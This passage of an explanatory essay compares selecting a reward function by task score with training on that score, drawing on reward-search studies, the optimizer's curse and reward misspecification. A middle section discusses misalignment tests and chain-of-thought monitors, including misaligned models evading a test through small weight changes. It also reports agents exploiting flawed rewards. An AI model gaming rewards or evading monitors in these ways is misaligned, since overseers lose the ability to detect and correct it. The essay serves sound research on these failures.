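The last three are easy to satisfy without solving the problem, or at least easier than g1. Suppose one response has the correct answer in a box but no step markers. Another has a wrong answer in a box, includes step markers and mentions the correct number somewhere along the way. An equal-weight average of the four primitives gives both responses 0.75. One formula that DERL found was

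g1 + 0.5 × g2 + 0.1 × (g3 + g4)

It gives the correct response 1.6 and the wrong one 0.7. The extra terms still provide some guidance when every attempt is wrong, but they no longer make up for a wrong answer.

The proposer is a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It can use only the names of the primitives, numbers, brackets and arithmetic signs. In each round it usually writes eight formulas, and the learner trains one policy on each. DERL then scores the policies on problems that they did not train on and gives each formula the value

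(score − average score of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

Training makes formulas with positive values more likely in the next round and formulas with negative values less likely. DERL uses the score to train the proposer, but never to train a policy directly. It treats the whole inner loop as a black box and does not calculate how a small change in the reward would affect the score, despite the word "differentiable" in the paper's title.

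Cheng and colleagues kept training, selection and final testing separate. They randomly split the original training data, using 80% to train the policies and 20% to score them. After the search, they discarded all of its policies, trained a new one on the full training set with the selected reward, and tested that policy once on a separate test set.

The fresh run was longer than the runs in the search. On household tasks, for example, it lasted 100 passes through the data instead of 40. The extra length matters because a reward like the corridor's candidate A, which can pass when training stops early, would have had more time to go wrong before the final test.

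### When extra reward terms do harm

The table compares the selected reward with the outcome reward alone and with an equal-weight average of all the primitives. The figures are percentages of problems solved or tasks completed.

| Test | Outcome reward | Equal-weight average | Selected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 59.1 | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
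| ALFWorld (household tasks), familiar types | 76.6 | 88.1 | 91.0 |
| ALFWorld, held-out types | 29.7 | 30.5 | 65.0 |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks), held-out types | 10.9 | 18.0 | 30.1 |

The MATH results are the clearest evidence about proxies. Adding a reward for correct formatting to the outcome reward lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 56.8%, and averaging all four primitives lowered it to 54.9%. An outer loop choosing between only the outcome reward and the average would have rejected the average if the validation scores had agreed with these test results. On GSM8K, similar additions raised accuracy by as much as 3.9 percentage points. The same terms can therefore help on one set of problems and hurt on another, which makes them hard to judge from the formula.

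Cheng and colleagues conclude that the policy gave up some reasoning for better formatting. This is plausible, but averaging also gives less weight to a correct answer, which alone could slow learning. The selected reward's advantage over the outcome reward was only 1.4 points, based on three training runs with different random seeds and given without a confidence interval. The evidence that selection avoided the harmful average is stronger than the evidence that it improved on the outcome reward.

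In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the formatting signal on GSM8K, so that giving it a positive weight would penalise correct formatting. The proposer was not told which sign was right, but it learned from the scores of the trained policies to give the signal a negative weight, which turned it back into a reward. The final policy reached 77.8%, compared with 79.2% for the original set of primitives and 75.8% for the outcome reward alone.

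However, a reversed signal is an easier problem than many spurious proxies, because it contains the same information and one change of sign repairs it. A more difficult proxy might help early in training and do harm only after the policy learned to exploit it. Of the four primitives, g4 seems the easiest to exploit, since a response that mentions many numbers is more likely to include the correct one. Yet removing g4 lowered the final accuracy to 77.9%, the largest drop from removing any one primitive. The differences are uncertain with only three seeds, but they suggest that an exploitable signal can still be useful at a suitable weight.

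### The large gain on household tasks

ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, such as putting a watch in a safe. Its primitives include task completion and three scores, one each for the first, middle and last third of an attempt. The agent labels each action, for example as exploration or planning, and the scores measure whether the actions match their labels.

For the held-out test, Cheng and colleagues trained on four of the six task types and tested on the other two. The success rate rose from 29.7% with the outcome reward to 65.0% with the selected reward. This increase is much larger than the variation between the four seeds. The 95% confidence interval was 60.8% to 69.3% for the selected reward and 26.3% to 34.7% for the average. A second version of DERL, which changes the reward during training, reached 76.4%.

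It is less clear how the search found a reward with this property, because the validation data came from the same task types as the training data. The selection score therefore did not measure performance on the held-out types. On familiar types, the selected reward beat the average by only about three points. The search may have selected it for that small advantage, with the much larger advantage on held-out types as a side effect. The selected reward generalised well, but this does not show that selecting on familiar tasks will usually produce rewards that do.

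Cheng and colleagues also compared DERL with RLVMR, an earlier method whose hand-designed rewards use the same kind of action labels. DERL had the higher average in all six ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tests, but in three of them RLVMR's result fell inside DERL's 95% confidence interval. The comparison is still useful for judging hand-made rewards, because the two methods start from similar signals and differ mainly in how they use them.

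### How much of the gain comes from selection?

Another experiment on GSM8K kept the available formulas the same and changed the proposer. Each search trained 56 policies, eight in each of seven rounds. Random search, which used the untrained proposer throughout and kept the formula with the best validation score, reached 76.5%. GPT-4o, given the formulas and scores from the previous round, reached 77.2%. The trained proposer reached 79.2%. The outcome reward with no search reached 75.8%.

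Random search, the closest of the three to selection alone, gained only 0.7 percentage points. Most of DERL's improvement depended on learning to write better candidates. Unlike Eureka's programs, GPT-4o's formulas did not improve from round to round, perhaps because GPT-4o received only a score for each formula, while Eureka's prompt also included details of training.

The random search nevertheless shows selection discarding bad rewards. In its fourth round, the average test accuracy of the eight policies fell to 54.6%, compared with about 75% in the other rounds. That is roughly the drop we would expect if two of the eight policies solved almost nothing. The final choice still did slightly better than the outcome reward, so the failures wasted computing time but did not damage the result.

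The formulas from one ALFWorld search show more directly what a failure can look like. One of the first eight was

g1 × (g2 − 1) / 2 + (g3 + 1) × (g4 − 1) × 2/3

Here g1 is task completion, and g2, g3 and g4 are label-matching scores, from 0 to 1, for the three parts of the attempt. Since g2 − 1 is never positive, completing the task either lowers the reward or leaves it unchanged. The policy trained on this formula completed no validation tasks and scored 0, so the formula could not be selected.

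Over the first four rounds of that search, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.87, mainly because the proposer stopped writing formulas that failed completely. But one formula in the first round had already scored 0.895, so training in this run made good candidates more common but did little to improve the best one. The scores are also less reliable for ranking good formulas than for telling good from bad. One formula that the proposer wrote three times in the same round scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879.

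All of these experiments used small models, with policies of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and only three or four seeds. People also chose the primitives in advance, and g1 was the task reward, so the proposer only had to find suitable ways to combine it with a few other signals, not a substitute for it. Letting a language model write any reward program, as Eureka does, allows more useful rewards but also more faulty ones.

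Even with four primitives, an odd formula could pass. One from the second round of the ALFWorld search simplifies to

g1 + 0.2 × g2 + 0.6 × g3 − 5 × g4 − 5

The formula's largest weight penalises actions that match their labels in the last third of an attempt, and that penalty can be five times the reward for completing the task. The trained policy still had a validation score of 0.898, among the highest in the search, presumably because an agent can mislabel its last few actions and still complete the task. The task score gave no reason to reject this formula, but a person reading it might well have rejected it. Cheng and colleagues recommend that people inspect the selected formulas before deployment, which is practical here because each is only a line or two long.

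## Is selecting on a score safer than training on it?

The outer loop rejects a reward function only when the policy trained on it scores badly. If the score is an imperfect measure of the intended objective, some policies will score well without doing what the designer wants. An agent that trains directly on such a score may learn to exploit its errors. Choosing among finished policies relies on the same score, so it may also favour policies that exploit those errors.

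Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that the two are very different. He was writing about tests for misalignment, which try to detect whether an AI model pursues something other than what its developers intended. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training language models, retells the argument with his numbers. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

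### MacDermott's argument

Suppose developers have a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them would produce an aligned model, one that does what they intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they trained 1,000 models, each on an idea drawn at random, they could expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 aligned models | 90 | 10 |
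| 900 misaligned models | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned. Developers who train one model at a time, throw away each failure and keep the first model that passes therefore have a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. On average they train between five and six models. The same result follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) = 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1

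Now suppose the developers penalise the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to evade, meaning that a small change to the weights of any model that fails would make it pass without changing whether it is aligned. If training makes only these small changes, all 1,000 models pass and 100 of them are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is back at 10%.

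The 50% follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10% also depends on a guess about what training does, as MacDermott acknowledges. A penalty might make some of the misaligned models aligned. If every model ends up passing, training on the test does as well as selection if it corrects 400 (just under half) of the 810 misaligned models that would have failed.

The 50% also assumes that the ideas work or fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if the first fails and the second passes, the odds that the second is aligned are 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or a 10% chance. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance is about 1%. Developers who keep going will eventually find a model that passes, so they need to account for the number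 of failures.

### From detectors to task return

In reward selection, the candidate rewards correspond to the training ideas, and a good enough task return corresponds to passing the test. The hidden property is that the policy meets the intended objective. The humanoid that covers ground by rolling passes a test of distance but doesn't meet that objective.

The analogy is closest when the learner never receives the task reward, because a policy can then exploit a flaw in the task return only if its shaped reward happens to lead it to do so. But in many searches the learner does receive the task reward, as with all three candidates in the corridor and with any potential-based shaping. If the task reward favours rolling, so does every candidate that gives it enough weight, and the learner is training on the flawed score whatever the outer loop does.

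Task return is also usually closer to the goal than a detector is. A detector only detects signs of a problem, and a model can stop showing those signs while still having the problem. In the maze, an agent cannot get the return without reaching the exit, so training on that reward would be safe, though it is too sparse to learn from. MacDermott's case against training on the test therefore applies to task return only where the return leaves out something that matters.

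Selection is also riskier here than in MacDermott's example because his developers keep the first model that passes, while the outer loop usually keeps the candidate with the highest score. Suppose 10% of candidates lead to the intended behaviour, 1% lead to an exploit that scores even higher, and the rest fail. A designer who accepts the first candidate above a fixed threshold gets the intended behaviour 10 times out of 11. A designer who trains 16 candidates and keeps the best gets the exploit if any of them finds it, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. With 400 independent candidates, the probability is 98%.

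Trying more candidates does harm here because the best exploit scores higher than the best policy that does the task as intended. If the order were reversed, a larger search would help. A designer who doesn't know which case applies can set a threshold in advance and stop at the first candidate that reaches it, but this gives up some task return.

### How much pressure does one choice apply?

One way to measure optimisation pressure is to count the bits of information about the score that can affect the result. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of K candidates conveys at most log2 K bits, so choosing one of 16 conveys at most 4.

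A choice among 16 rewards can convey much less than its maximum of 4 bits. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) measured how much chance variation in the data affects the choice when analysts look at many results and report the most striking one. Chance has little influence when one candidate is clearly better than the others. For example, if repeated searches would pick the same reward 90% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other 15, the choice carries only about 0.86 bits.

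Training on a score can absorb far more information from it than selecting on it can. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article on fine-tuning language models, estimates that policy-gradient methods, which make the actions in an episode more likely if it went better than expected, absorb roughly one bit per episode. Each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends on what the agent did, and only the number depends on the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that number conveys about one bit.

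One of the article's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to 320,000 bits. A designer would have to pick the best of 16 candidates 80,000 times to use that many bits. The estimate is an upper limit, since a policy that fails every attempt learns nothing, and Thinking Machines note that other kinds of reinforcement learning may extract more from each episode. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, since a single bit is enough to choose a rolling humanoid instead of a running one.

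A second measure compares the winner with what the proposer normally produces. Give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the proposer's candidates that score lower. A single random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of K independent candidates falls below u only if all K do, which has probability u^K. The probability density of the winner's rank is the derivative:

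density = K · u^(K−1)

This is never more than K, so picking the best of K cannot make any type of candidate more than K times as likely as it was. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a family of bounds on this kind of selection, the most extreme of which leads to the same factor. In the example above, the exploit went from 1% to 15%, just under the limit of 16%. If one candidate in a million leads to an exploit, picking the best of 16 would select such a candidate at most 16 times in a million.

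Training has no such limit. An agent moving at random finds the maze's ten-move route about once in a million episodes, but after training has rewarded that route a few times, the agent may follow it in nearly every episode. Selection alone rarely finds such unusual behaviour, good or bad, so the inner loop has to train.

The average of the logarithm of that density, taken over possible winners, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as the winner becomes less typical of the proposer:

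KL divergence ≤ ln K − (K − 1)/K

For K = 16 the limit is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. If there are two equally likely outcomes, for instance, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large K is. The formula is nearly exact when there are so many possible outcomes that the same one seldom comes up twice.

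All these limits are relative to what the proposer and the learner produce together, and the policies being compared have already been trained for thousands of episodes on their own rewards. If half of the candidates lead to rolling humanoids, a limit of 16 times that share exceeds 100% and so offers no protection.

### When selection turns into training

Repeated rounds add pressure because each one starts from the results of the last. Suppose a proposer could learn the exact distribution of first-round winners and draw its next 16 candidates from it. Each new candidate would be as good as the best of 16, and the second-round winner would fall below rank u with probability (u^16)^16 = u^256. After R such rounds of K candidates each, the winner would be as extreme as the best of K^R independent candidates.

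| Search | Policies trained | Most that any outcome's probability can be multiplied by | Limit on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.84 |
| Best of 80, all proposed at once | 80 | 80 | 3.39 |
| Five rounds of 16, each drawn from the previous winners' distribution | 80 | 1,048,576 | 12.86 |

The last two searches train the same number of policies, but the one with feedback could turn a one-in-a-million exploit into a likely winner. No real proposer follows this ideal exactly. A language model that rewrites the last winner may produce poor variants, which weakens the selection pressure. It may also produce a reward function that it would never have proposed in the first round, and then the limit in the table no longer applies. Eureka's prompts also include task scores recorded during training, so they give the model more information than which candidate won.

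Whether the designer is selecting on the score or training on it therefore depends on what the score can change. If the list of candidate rewards is fixed, the score affects only which one the designer keeps. When scores are fed back to the proposer, they also affect which rewards it writes next. If the designer uses the score to update the proposer's weights, as DERL does, the proposer is itself an agent whose action is writing a reward and whose own reward is the score of the resulting policy. It can then learn to write rewards that exploit a flaw in the score.

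The proposer may still receive little training. A DERL search that scores 56 policies gives it about 56 bits, by the same rough count of one bit per episode, compared with 320,000 in the mathematics run. But a proposer trained on many thousands of scored policies would be under the same kind of optimisation pressure as any other agent, and MacDermott's 50% would not apply to it.

### Too much selection

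Choosing from a fixed list of candidates can also go wrong, as an experiment with language models showed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared selecting on an imperfect score with training on it. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then use it to improve a language model. Asking people to check the results is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then either trained the language model on a proxy's score or sampled n responses and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. They used the gold model to check the results of both methods.

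With both methods, the gold score at first rose and then fell as the pressure increased. For selection, the results fitted

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at d = α/β, so four times the divergence that gives the best result wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 responses per choice, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

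Training used far more KL divergence than selection for the same effect. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using the divergence to compare the two methods, since a policy can change a lot without affecting either score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike. Training began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but its peak gold score was higher.

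This weakens any claim that selection is safer at every level of optimisation pressure, because much of its safety in this experiment came from applying less pressure. It doesn't refute MacDermott's argument, which assumes a test that a model can evade with a tiny change. These proxies were probably harder to evade. Gao and colleagues also selected single responses from one model, whereas a reward search selects among policies that were each trained on a different reward, so a designer can't use their figures to decide how many candidates are too many.

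### Few good candidates and a weak test

MacDermott considers the objection that his numbers are too hopeful. If only 1% of ideas give an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds after passing are 1/99 × 2, so selection raises the chance of an aligned model only from 1% to about 2%. Selecting by task return would likewise help a designer little if the proposer almost never writes a reward that leads to the intended behaviour and the task return barely distinguishes that behaviour from the alternatives.

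Several weak tests can substitute for a strong one if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Seven tests like this one would raise the odds to 128/99, a 56% chance. Independent errors are hard to get, however. Training five policies on the same reward and scoring each gives some protection against a lucky run, but if the reward reliably produces a humanoid that rolls, the distance covered will be misleading for all five.

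### When training on the score is the better choice

A published reply to MacDermott accepts the odds formula but points out that training can change both of its factors. Training on a test usually makes the test less informative, but it may also increase the share of models that are aligned. Whether training beats selection depends on which effect is larger. In the original example, suppose that training on the test makes every model pass but also raises the aligned share from 10% to 60%. Then 60% of the passing models are aligned, compared with 50% under selection. If training raises the share only to 30%, selection is better.

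The first case is often the realistic one for task return. A policy trained on a reward for reaching the exit will usually reach the exit if it receives that reward often enough to learn. Keeping the reward out of training would make it a more independent test but leave the designer with fewer policies worth testing. Including it in the candidate reward functions makes more sense than holding it out when the task return has few known gaps and no easy exploit.

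The reply also argues that a test held in reserve is of little use to a developer with the budget for only one training run, because if the model fails, there is no other to use. For developers with larger budgets, it recommends using trial runs to learn which training ideas are good and then concentrating on the best, instead of drawing ideas at random until a model passes. Reward selection already does something similar, since the designer keeps the winning reward as well as the policy and can train on that reward again.

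### When both measures fail on the same cases

Selection loses much of its advantage if the shaped reward and the task return share a flaw. Suppose a fault in the simulator lets a humanoid slide forward without moving its legs. Sliding would earn a high shaped reward for forward speed and a high task return for distance. The inner loop could therefore teach the humanoid to exploit the fault, even though it never trains on the task return.

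If half of MacDermott's 900 misaligned models had been trained on a measure that shares the test's flaw, and all of those passed, the number of misaligned models that pass would rise from 90 to 495. The 90 aligned models that pass would then make up only 15% of all passing models.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some measures for training and keeping others for evaluation only, and stresses that what matters is how much the measures' failures overlap. This is hard to judge in advance because training on one measure sometimes weakened another that was kept out of training, as the experiments in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found. Repeatedly checking the held-out measure can also turn into optimising for it.

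A reward search selects its winner by task return, so a high return is weak evidence that the winner meets the intended objective. Scoring the winner again on new episodes would show whether it had been lucky, but would still miss anything the task return doesn't measure. A designer who chose the humanoid's reward by distance would learn more from a measure that neither loop used, such as how long the torso stays upright, or from watching a video of it run. If the designer finds the humanoid rolling and goes back to the search, the new measure has become part of the selection too, and the next winner will need a different check.

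## How far can the winner's score be trusted?

Suppose 16 candidate rewards for the maze produce 16 policies, each of which finds the exit in exactly half of its episodes. The designer doesn't know this, so they run each policy 100 times and count the exits. Each count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so most of the counts fall between 40 and 60. The designer keeps the policy with the highest count, which will be about 59 on average. Each count is as likely to be too low as too high, but a policy whose count is too high is more likely to be chosen.

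Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They were thinking of analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate depends only on the number of options and the standard deviation of the errors:

| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Overestimate if the standard deviation is 0.05 |
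|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 0.15 |

The first two rows are Smith and Winkler's examples, and the others come from the same calculation. Eureka trained up to 400 policies for one task.

Even when the candidates are not equally good, the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that requires only unbiased estimates. The proof compares the winner with the candidate that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best candidate's, because it won, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's. The best candidate's error averages zero, so the winner's average error is zero or more.

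The overestimate shrinks as the candidates become easier to tell apart. With three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate averages 0.54 standard deviations, and the best candidate wins 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate averages 0.07 and the best candidate wins 98% of the time. The 2006 paper gave the first overestimate as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation.

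In the maze example, all 16 policies are equally good, so the harm comes from believing the winner's score, not from choosing the winner. If the designer had decided in advance to use only a policy that exits at least 55% of the time, the winner would have about a 96% chance of passing, although none of the policies is good enough. Comparing the winner's score with that of a single hand-made reward has the same problem, because only the winner's score was selected as the highest of 16.

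Running every policy on the same 100 mazes helps a little, because an unusually easy set of mazes then raises all the counts together instead of favouring one policy. Smith and Winkler also give examples of this case, in which positively correlated errors reduce the expected overestimate.

### New episodes and new seeds

A better remedy is to run the winner on 100 new episodes and discard the old count. The new count will average 50, because it wasn't used to choose the winner. This works only if the designer has already chosen the winner. If they test five finalists on new episodes and keep the highest, its score will again be too high on average, though by less. With 1,000 episodes each, five equally good finalists would give an overestimate of just under 0.02.

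New episodes test the policy but not the reward that produced it. Training is also random, because the agent starts from random weights and explores at random. The seed, a number the designer gives the program, fixes those random choices. Suppose that, for each of the 16 rewards, half of all seeds produce a policy that exits 90% of the time and the other half produce one that exits 10% of the time. The designer trains one policy on each reward. About eight of the policies exit 90% of the time, and the winner scores about 94 out of 100. In 100 new episodes it exits about 90 times, so the policy is good. But if the designer retrains on the winning reward with new seeds, the resulting policies exit only about 50% of the time on average.

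A designer who deploys the tested policy therefore needs only new episodes, but one who plans to train again on the winning reward also needs to train more policies with new seeds. The final comparisons for Eureka and DERL both used fresh training runs. But a few seeds give only a rough estimate. In the example, five new runs would all turn out well about 3% of the time.

Smith and Winkler recommend a correction that needs no new runs, which is to move each score towards what the designer would have expected before seeing it:

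corrected score = m + w × (score − m), where w = V / (V + noise variance)

Here m is the mean of the candidates' true values and V is their variance. If the true success rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.05, then w is one half and a winner that scores 0.62 probably has a true success rate of about 0.56. The correction can also change the winner if the designer tested some candidates more than others. A candidate with 7 exits in 10 episodes drops from 0.70 to about 0.52, while one with 65 exits in 100 drops only from 0.65 to about 0.58 and becomes the winner.

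Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing what to expect beforehand. In a reward search, the other candidates' scores provide an estimate, since their variance is roughly V plus the noise variance. But the formula assumes that the true values are roughly normal, which they aren't when half the candidates fail completely.

### A gridworld with a four-number reward

Retesting the winning reward on new seeds helps correct for luck, but it still uses the same learner. Booth and colleagues tested what happens when the learner changes too. They call a reward overfit to one or more learners if another reward does worse with those learners but better across a wider range of learners. The term comes from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples well but fail on new ones.

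They used a version of Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld on which Niekum evolved rewards. The grid has 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells and some internal walls, with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating satisfies its hunger for one step. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

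The training reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

In this notation the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might also give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because an agent has to drink before it can eat. The reward doesn't use the agent's position, so it leaves much less room for overfitting than one of Eureka's programs.

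Booth and colleagues scored each reward by summing the task metric over every training episode, not just by measuring the finished policy. Their score therefore favours fast learning, and a reward that slowly produces an excellent policy could score lower than one that quickly produces a fair one.

### The same rewards with other learners

Each of the four numbers in the reward function could take nine values between −1 and 1. Booth and colleagues removed the reward functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes, and repeated this with different discount factors and a different learning rate.

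They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. It was 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that the two rankings put 56% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

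Some of this disagreement must be noise, because even two rankings made with the same learner would differ with only ten agents per reward. To get stronger evidence, Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on some of the rewards. The table shows the average scores from these runs, rounded to the nearest thousand. The 90% intervals extend about 7,600 either side of each average.

| Reward and its place in the first search | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
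|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], first at γ = 0.99 | 98,000 | 107,000 | 101,000 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], second at γ = 0.99 | 99,000 | 82,000 | 10,000 |
| [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5], first at γ = 0.8 | 81,000 | 88,000 | – |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1], first at γ = 0.5 | 60,000 | – | 99,000 |

At γ = 0.8, the winner of the first search scored 88,000 in the new runs, while a reward outside that search's top three scored 107,000. The noise in the original ten runs therefore led to a worse choice as well as an inflated score. This is not surprising with so many candidates. If 5,196 rewards were equally good, the winner's score would be about 3.7 standard deviations too high on average.

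The first two rewards are practically tied at γ = 0.99, but only the first still works at γ = 0.5. The likely reason is that the second reward penalises the agent more for being hungry and not thirsty (−0.1) than for being hungry and thirsty (−0.05), so drinking while hungry makes its immediate reward worse. With γ = 0.99, the meals that follow more than make up for this. With γ = 0.5, a meal ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, and the agent does better to stay thirsty. The first reward has the same penalty in both states, so drinking doesn't lower the immediate reward. A designer who tested only at γ = 0.99 could not have told from the scores which reward depended on the discount factor.

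The first reward did well at all three discount factors, which shows that a reward can transfer even when most of the ranking does not. But the first reward's score fell from 98,000 to 54,000 when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, and another reward scored 77,000 at the higher rate.

Booth and colleagues also compared algorithms. Because this takes longer, they used only 107 rewards, which people had written in the user study described below. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network) and A2C (which, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly). Four of the six correlations between algorithms were within 0.1 of zero. The other two were 0.13, between PPO and Q-learning, and 0.25, between PPO and A2C. With only 107 rewards, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily go undetected. The task metric itself, with no shaping,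 was the best reward for both PPO and A2C.

Agents trained with the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored an average of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this reward because the difference was so large, then trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The new averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The reward still worked far better with DDQN, but the gap had shrunk by almost half, as one would expect when two scores are selected for being far apart.

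### Thirty practitioners with an hour each

Booth and colleagues tested whether people overfit in the same way by asking 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the top ten earned a small bonus. They tried about four rewards on average. All but one participant shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

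Afterwards, Booth and colleagues trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward that each participant had tried. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if one of the rejected rewards beat it by at least 20,000, or four fed steps per episode, with any of the three algorithms. Of 22 participants, 15 (68%) had overfit. The count left out people who had tried only one reward and those whose final reward was wrong even in easy layouts. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

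The 68% figure probably overstates the problem, because a rejected reward had three chances to beat the submitted one and each score was an average of only ten runs. Booth and colleagues also report a stricter count, in which a rejected reward had to be better on average across all three algorithms. 11 of 24 participants (46%) met that standard. Neither count is limited to participants whose submitted reward was better with their own algorithm and settings, as the definition of overfitting requires, so both may include people who simply chose badly.

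Booth and colleagues also tested the submitted rewards without relying on a learner. They used value iteration, a planning method, to calculate a near-optimal policy for each reward in every layout of food and water. For 53% of participants, that policy did worse on the task than it should have in at least some layouts. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. The software moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained five agents saw at most five of the 12 layouts.

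One participant submitted the rewards [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], reasoning that being fed and not thirsty was best, being both hungry and thirsty was worst, and not being thirsty mattered more than not being hungry. This is a sensible ranking of the four states, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, and it can collect 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking forever.

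If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the small grid, the agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way there and about 9 for eating until it becomes thirsty. It then loses 0.35 on the step when thirst sets in and 9 on the walk back. The total is about 2.4 over 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for drinking. On about six trips in ten, the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

An agent that only drinks scores zero on the task, so the outer loop would reject this reward if the learner found that policy. If training stopped before then, or used an easy layout, the outer loop might accept it. Most participants (83%) ranked the states in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

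All of this evidence comes from one small gridworld, where participants, mostly students, chose rewards within an hour. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks need study. A professional would usually have more time to test a reward, and a search over longer reward programs would have many more ways to overfit. The experiments show that a reward's rank can depend heavily on the learner, but they don't show how often this happens in robotics or language models.

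### More capable learners

A designer may also replace the learner with a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by fixing a flawed reward and varying the agent. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each one and scored them on a separate true reward, much as an outer loop does. The largest neural network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

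With five of the nine training rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, suddenly in four cases. In one traffic task, a policy controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the training reward favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped the joining cars on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which outnumbered them, never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped cars never arrived.

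A designer who searched with small networks to save computing time would have seen the cars merge and might well have kept this reward. Retesting it with the larger network would have exposed the fault, but extrapolating from the small networks would not have been enough because the behaviour changed abruptly.

Besides network size, training time and the precision of the agent's control also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, under a flawed reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell as training continued. In a traffic task, letting the agent control the cars more precisely lowered the true reward but left the training reward about the same. Agents also exploited several flawed rewards that correlated strongly with the true one, so a high correlation does not reliably rule out exploitation.

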